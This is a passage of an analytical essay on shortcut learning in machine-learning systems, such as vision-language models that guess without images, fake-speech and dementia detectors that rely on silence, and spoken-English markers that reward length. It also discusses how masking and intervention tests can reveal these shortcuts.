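Models that answer questions about pictures have the same weakness. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the multiple-choice questions from MMMU, a test of college-level knowledge, without the pictures, and it got 52.3% right. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracy of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams.

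A model can answer questions about images or video without seeing them by using general knowledge or regularities in the test. Brown and colleagues separate the two by training a text-only model on four fifths of a test's questions, scoring it on the remaining fifth, and repeating this until every question has a score. On MMMU, training changed the score little, so GPT-4o's success without the images mostly reflects general knowledge. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning from video, training raised the score by 17.9 points. More than half of the counting questions in VSI-Bench have the answer "2".

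After a video model was trained on 10,000 questions made from the same templates as VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it. Most of the improvement may therefore be better guessing. Someone who saw only the score with video could mistake it for a large improvement in judging space.

This still doesn't prove that the model guesses when it has the video. After Brown and colleagues removed the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess, training improved the score by 17.4 points with the video but only 11.7 without it. Some of what the model learned therefore seems to depend on the video.

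*Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (Singla, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower score for guessing. Six open models correctly answered 40% to 69% of the paper's basic questions with the picture and 5% to 9% without it. The scores without the picture may understate how well the models can guess, because a model that declines to answer is marked wrong even if it could have guessed correctly.

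Another model then wrote harder questions about the same pictures. Accuracy fell for all 11 models tested, in one case from 49.8% to 10.0%. The paper presents this as a way to measure reliance on text, but accuracy more likely fell because the questions were harder. Human reviewers had to correct 43% of the reference answers for the hardest set, which suggests that even writing the answers was difficult. If a model can rarely answer the basic questions from text alone, losing textual clues can't explain a 40-point drop.

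### Listening to the wrong part of the recording

All the tests so far compare a model's reliance on the evidence with its reliance on something outside it, such as a language prior or the wording of a question. They can miss a model that relies entirely on the recording but uses the wrong part of it.

Detectors of fake speech are the clearest case of shortcut learning in other systems. Many researchers train them on ASVspoof 2019, a collection of real and synthetic recordings. *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (2021) found that strong detectors did worse when the silence at the beginning and end of these recordings was removed. The real recordings have more of this silence, so a detector can score well by measuring it.

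Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, tested this in a way that separates the three claims. They trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of the speech network WavLM, using audio with and without the silence at the ends, and tested every classifier on both kinds of audio. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector is set to reject real speech as often as it accepts fakes.

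- Classifiers trained and tested without the silence made more errors than those trained and tested with it, at every layer. The silence therefore contains useful information about which recordings are fake.
- When classifiers had trained with the silence and lost it only in the test, their error rate rose by 6.3 to 19.9 points. They were evidently using it, although some of the rise could come from the unfamiliar input.
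- On recordings of public figures from outside ASVspoof, classifiers on three of the layers did better if they had trained without the silence, even when the test recordings kept theirs. For those layers, learning from silence did harm on new data. At other layers the results were mixed.

A masking test designed for speech recognisers would not help with a fake-speech detector that treats a longer opening silence as a sign of real speech. Silencing the first word of a fake recording lengthens the opening silence, which could make the detector more likely to accept the recording as real.

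### Silence in medical recordings

The same problem is harder to judge in medicine. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues. The paper separated recordings into the participant's speech, the interviewer's speech and silence. On the Pitt corpus, a collection used in dementia research, classifiers reached nearly 100% accuracy from the silence alone.

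In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) looked for the same effect in five other collections. The table gives their weighted F1 scores with wav2vec 2.0 features. Weighted F1 runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

| Collection | What the classifier predicts | Full recording | Silence only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 |
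| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| UCLASS | Where the recording was made | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The UCLASS result shows that silence can reveal the room or the equipment. If patients and healthy volunteers were recorded in different rooms, a classifier could learn to recognise the room instead of the illness.

The medical results are less alarming than they first appear. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set had about three people. In DAIC-WOZ, 76% of participants are not depressed, and answering "not depressed" every time would score about 0.66. For the two Parkinson's collections, classifiers did clearly worse on silence than on the full recordings. Training a classifier on silence shows only that labels can be guessed from silence, just as the hypothesis-only model showed only that SNLI labels can be guessed from the hypothesis.

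Silence can also be a symptom. *Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) found that including silence improved the separation of healthy people from those with dementia by 10% to 15%. The paper suggests that the silences reflect hesitation and trouble finding words. A doctor would want a classifier to use those pauses but not the background noise in them. A test could keep every pause at its original length and replace the background noise with that of another recording. If the predictions changed, the classifier was using the background noise.

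In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from recordings of people describing a picture, with a balanced accuracy of 87%. They added noise or echo to the recordings. They also measured how the noise changed the network's internal activity, then made the same change to that activity directly, leaving the recordings unaltered. At the most sensitive layer, the change corresponding to the loudest noise reversed 42% of the diagnoses. Making the opposite change moved the classifier's scores in the other direction.

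The noise level affects the classifier's diagnosis. But noise levels did not differ significantly between patients and healthy people in the original recordings, so the classifier is unlikely to have scored well by using them. It fails when conditions change, even though it has not learned a shortcut in the usual sense. This is still a concern for doctors, since clinics are noisy.

Finding information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Kopar and colleagues could read the noise level from every layer, but only the intervention showed that this information influenced the answer. Zhang measured word rarity in PARSeq's decoder without a similar intervention, so we can't tell from that measurement whether word rarity influences the output.

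### Marks for speaking longer

Sometimes a system gives too much weight to a legitimate cue. People who speak a second language well tend to say more, so a long answer is some evidence of ability, but a learner can also just keep talking. In *Controlling Implicit Shortcut Reliance in L2 Spoken English Auto-markers*, Gao, Gales and Knill (2026) describe an older essay-marking program that gave top marks to an essay that repeated the same paragraphs 37 times, while a human reader gave it the lowest mark.

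Researchers tested two systems that automatically mark spoken English, one using a transcript and the other using the audio. They counted a system as relying on a shortcut when its marks correlated much more strongly with a feature such as length than human marks did.

| Marker | Feature | Correlation with human marks | Correlation with the marker's own marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Number of words | 0.659 | 0.872 |
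| Audio | Speaking time | 0.450 | 0.705 |

Both markers meet the definition, but so would an ideal one. Human marks depend partly on things that no transcript contains, including the examiner's mood. The best possible prediction from a transcript leaves those out, so it correlates more strongly with anything the transcript does contain. For ordinary correlations, the relation is:

marker's correlation with length = human correlation with length / marker's correlation with human marks

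The transcript marker's correlation with human marks is 0.758, so the formula gives 0.659/0.758, or 0.87, almost exactly what Gao and colleagues observed. For the audio marker it gives 0.450/0.612, or 0.74, slightly more than the observed 0.705. The formula is only approximate for the rank correlations the study uses, but the excess is no larger than good prediction would produce.

Another of their results is better evidence. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model with no training on this task, matched human marks about as well as the transcript marker (0.755), but its marks correlated less with the number of words (0.733). So a marker can be equally accurate while depending less on length. The audio marker has a more basic problem, because it matched the human marks less well (0.612) than a word count would have (0.659).

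Gao and colleagues reduce the dependence by changing what the marker is trained to minimise:

L = −ρ(marker, human) + λ ρ(marker, length)

Here ρ is the rank correlation and λ sets the size of the penalty. With λ at about 0.13, the transcript marker's correlation with word count fell to the human level, and its accuracy remained competitive. The audio marker needed a λ of about 0.17 and lost somewhat more accuracy. Correlations with the speech recogniser's confidence, which was not penalised, changed little.

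These figures come from learners who were answering normally, so they don't show what happens when someone tries to cheat. To test this, researchers could repeat part of each real answer and see whether the mark goes up.

### Where masking would work

Masking tells us most about a speech recogniser when three conditions hold, and other tasks meet them to different degrees.

The first is that researchers can remove the evidence for one part of the output without removing the evidence for the rest. This is easier with printed letters than with speech, because each letter occupies its own patch of the image and leaves little trace in its neighbours. Joined handwriting is closer to speech. In dementia recordings, a pause and the background noise occupy the same stretch of audio, so cutting out that stretch removes both.

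Researchers also need to know what a guess would look like. For English text, they can use word lists and counts of letter sequences to predict that a reader relying on a prior will fill the gap in "VE_ICLES" with an *H*. They had no comparable source for fake speech. Somebody had to notice that the real recordings had longer silences before anyone could test for reliance on that difference.

Finally, a test that hides evidence needs some other part of the output left to score. A transcript contains many symbols, so a test can hide some and count errors in the others. A dementia classifier gives one answer for the whole recording, and a language inference model gives one for each pair of sentences. Hiding evidence changes that single answer and leaves no other output for comparison. For such models, swapping the evidence or altering one suspected cue is more informative.

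Reading text in photographs meets all three conditions, and masking could help answer the question Zhang's comparison left open. Researchers would train one encoder with both a CTC output and an autoregressive decoder, cover single letters in common and rare words, and count errors on the letters still visible. If the decoder were the main source of the prior, covering a letter in a common word should add more errors to the decoder's output than to the CTC output.
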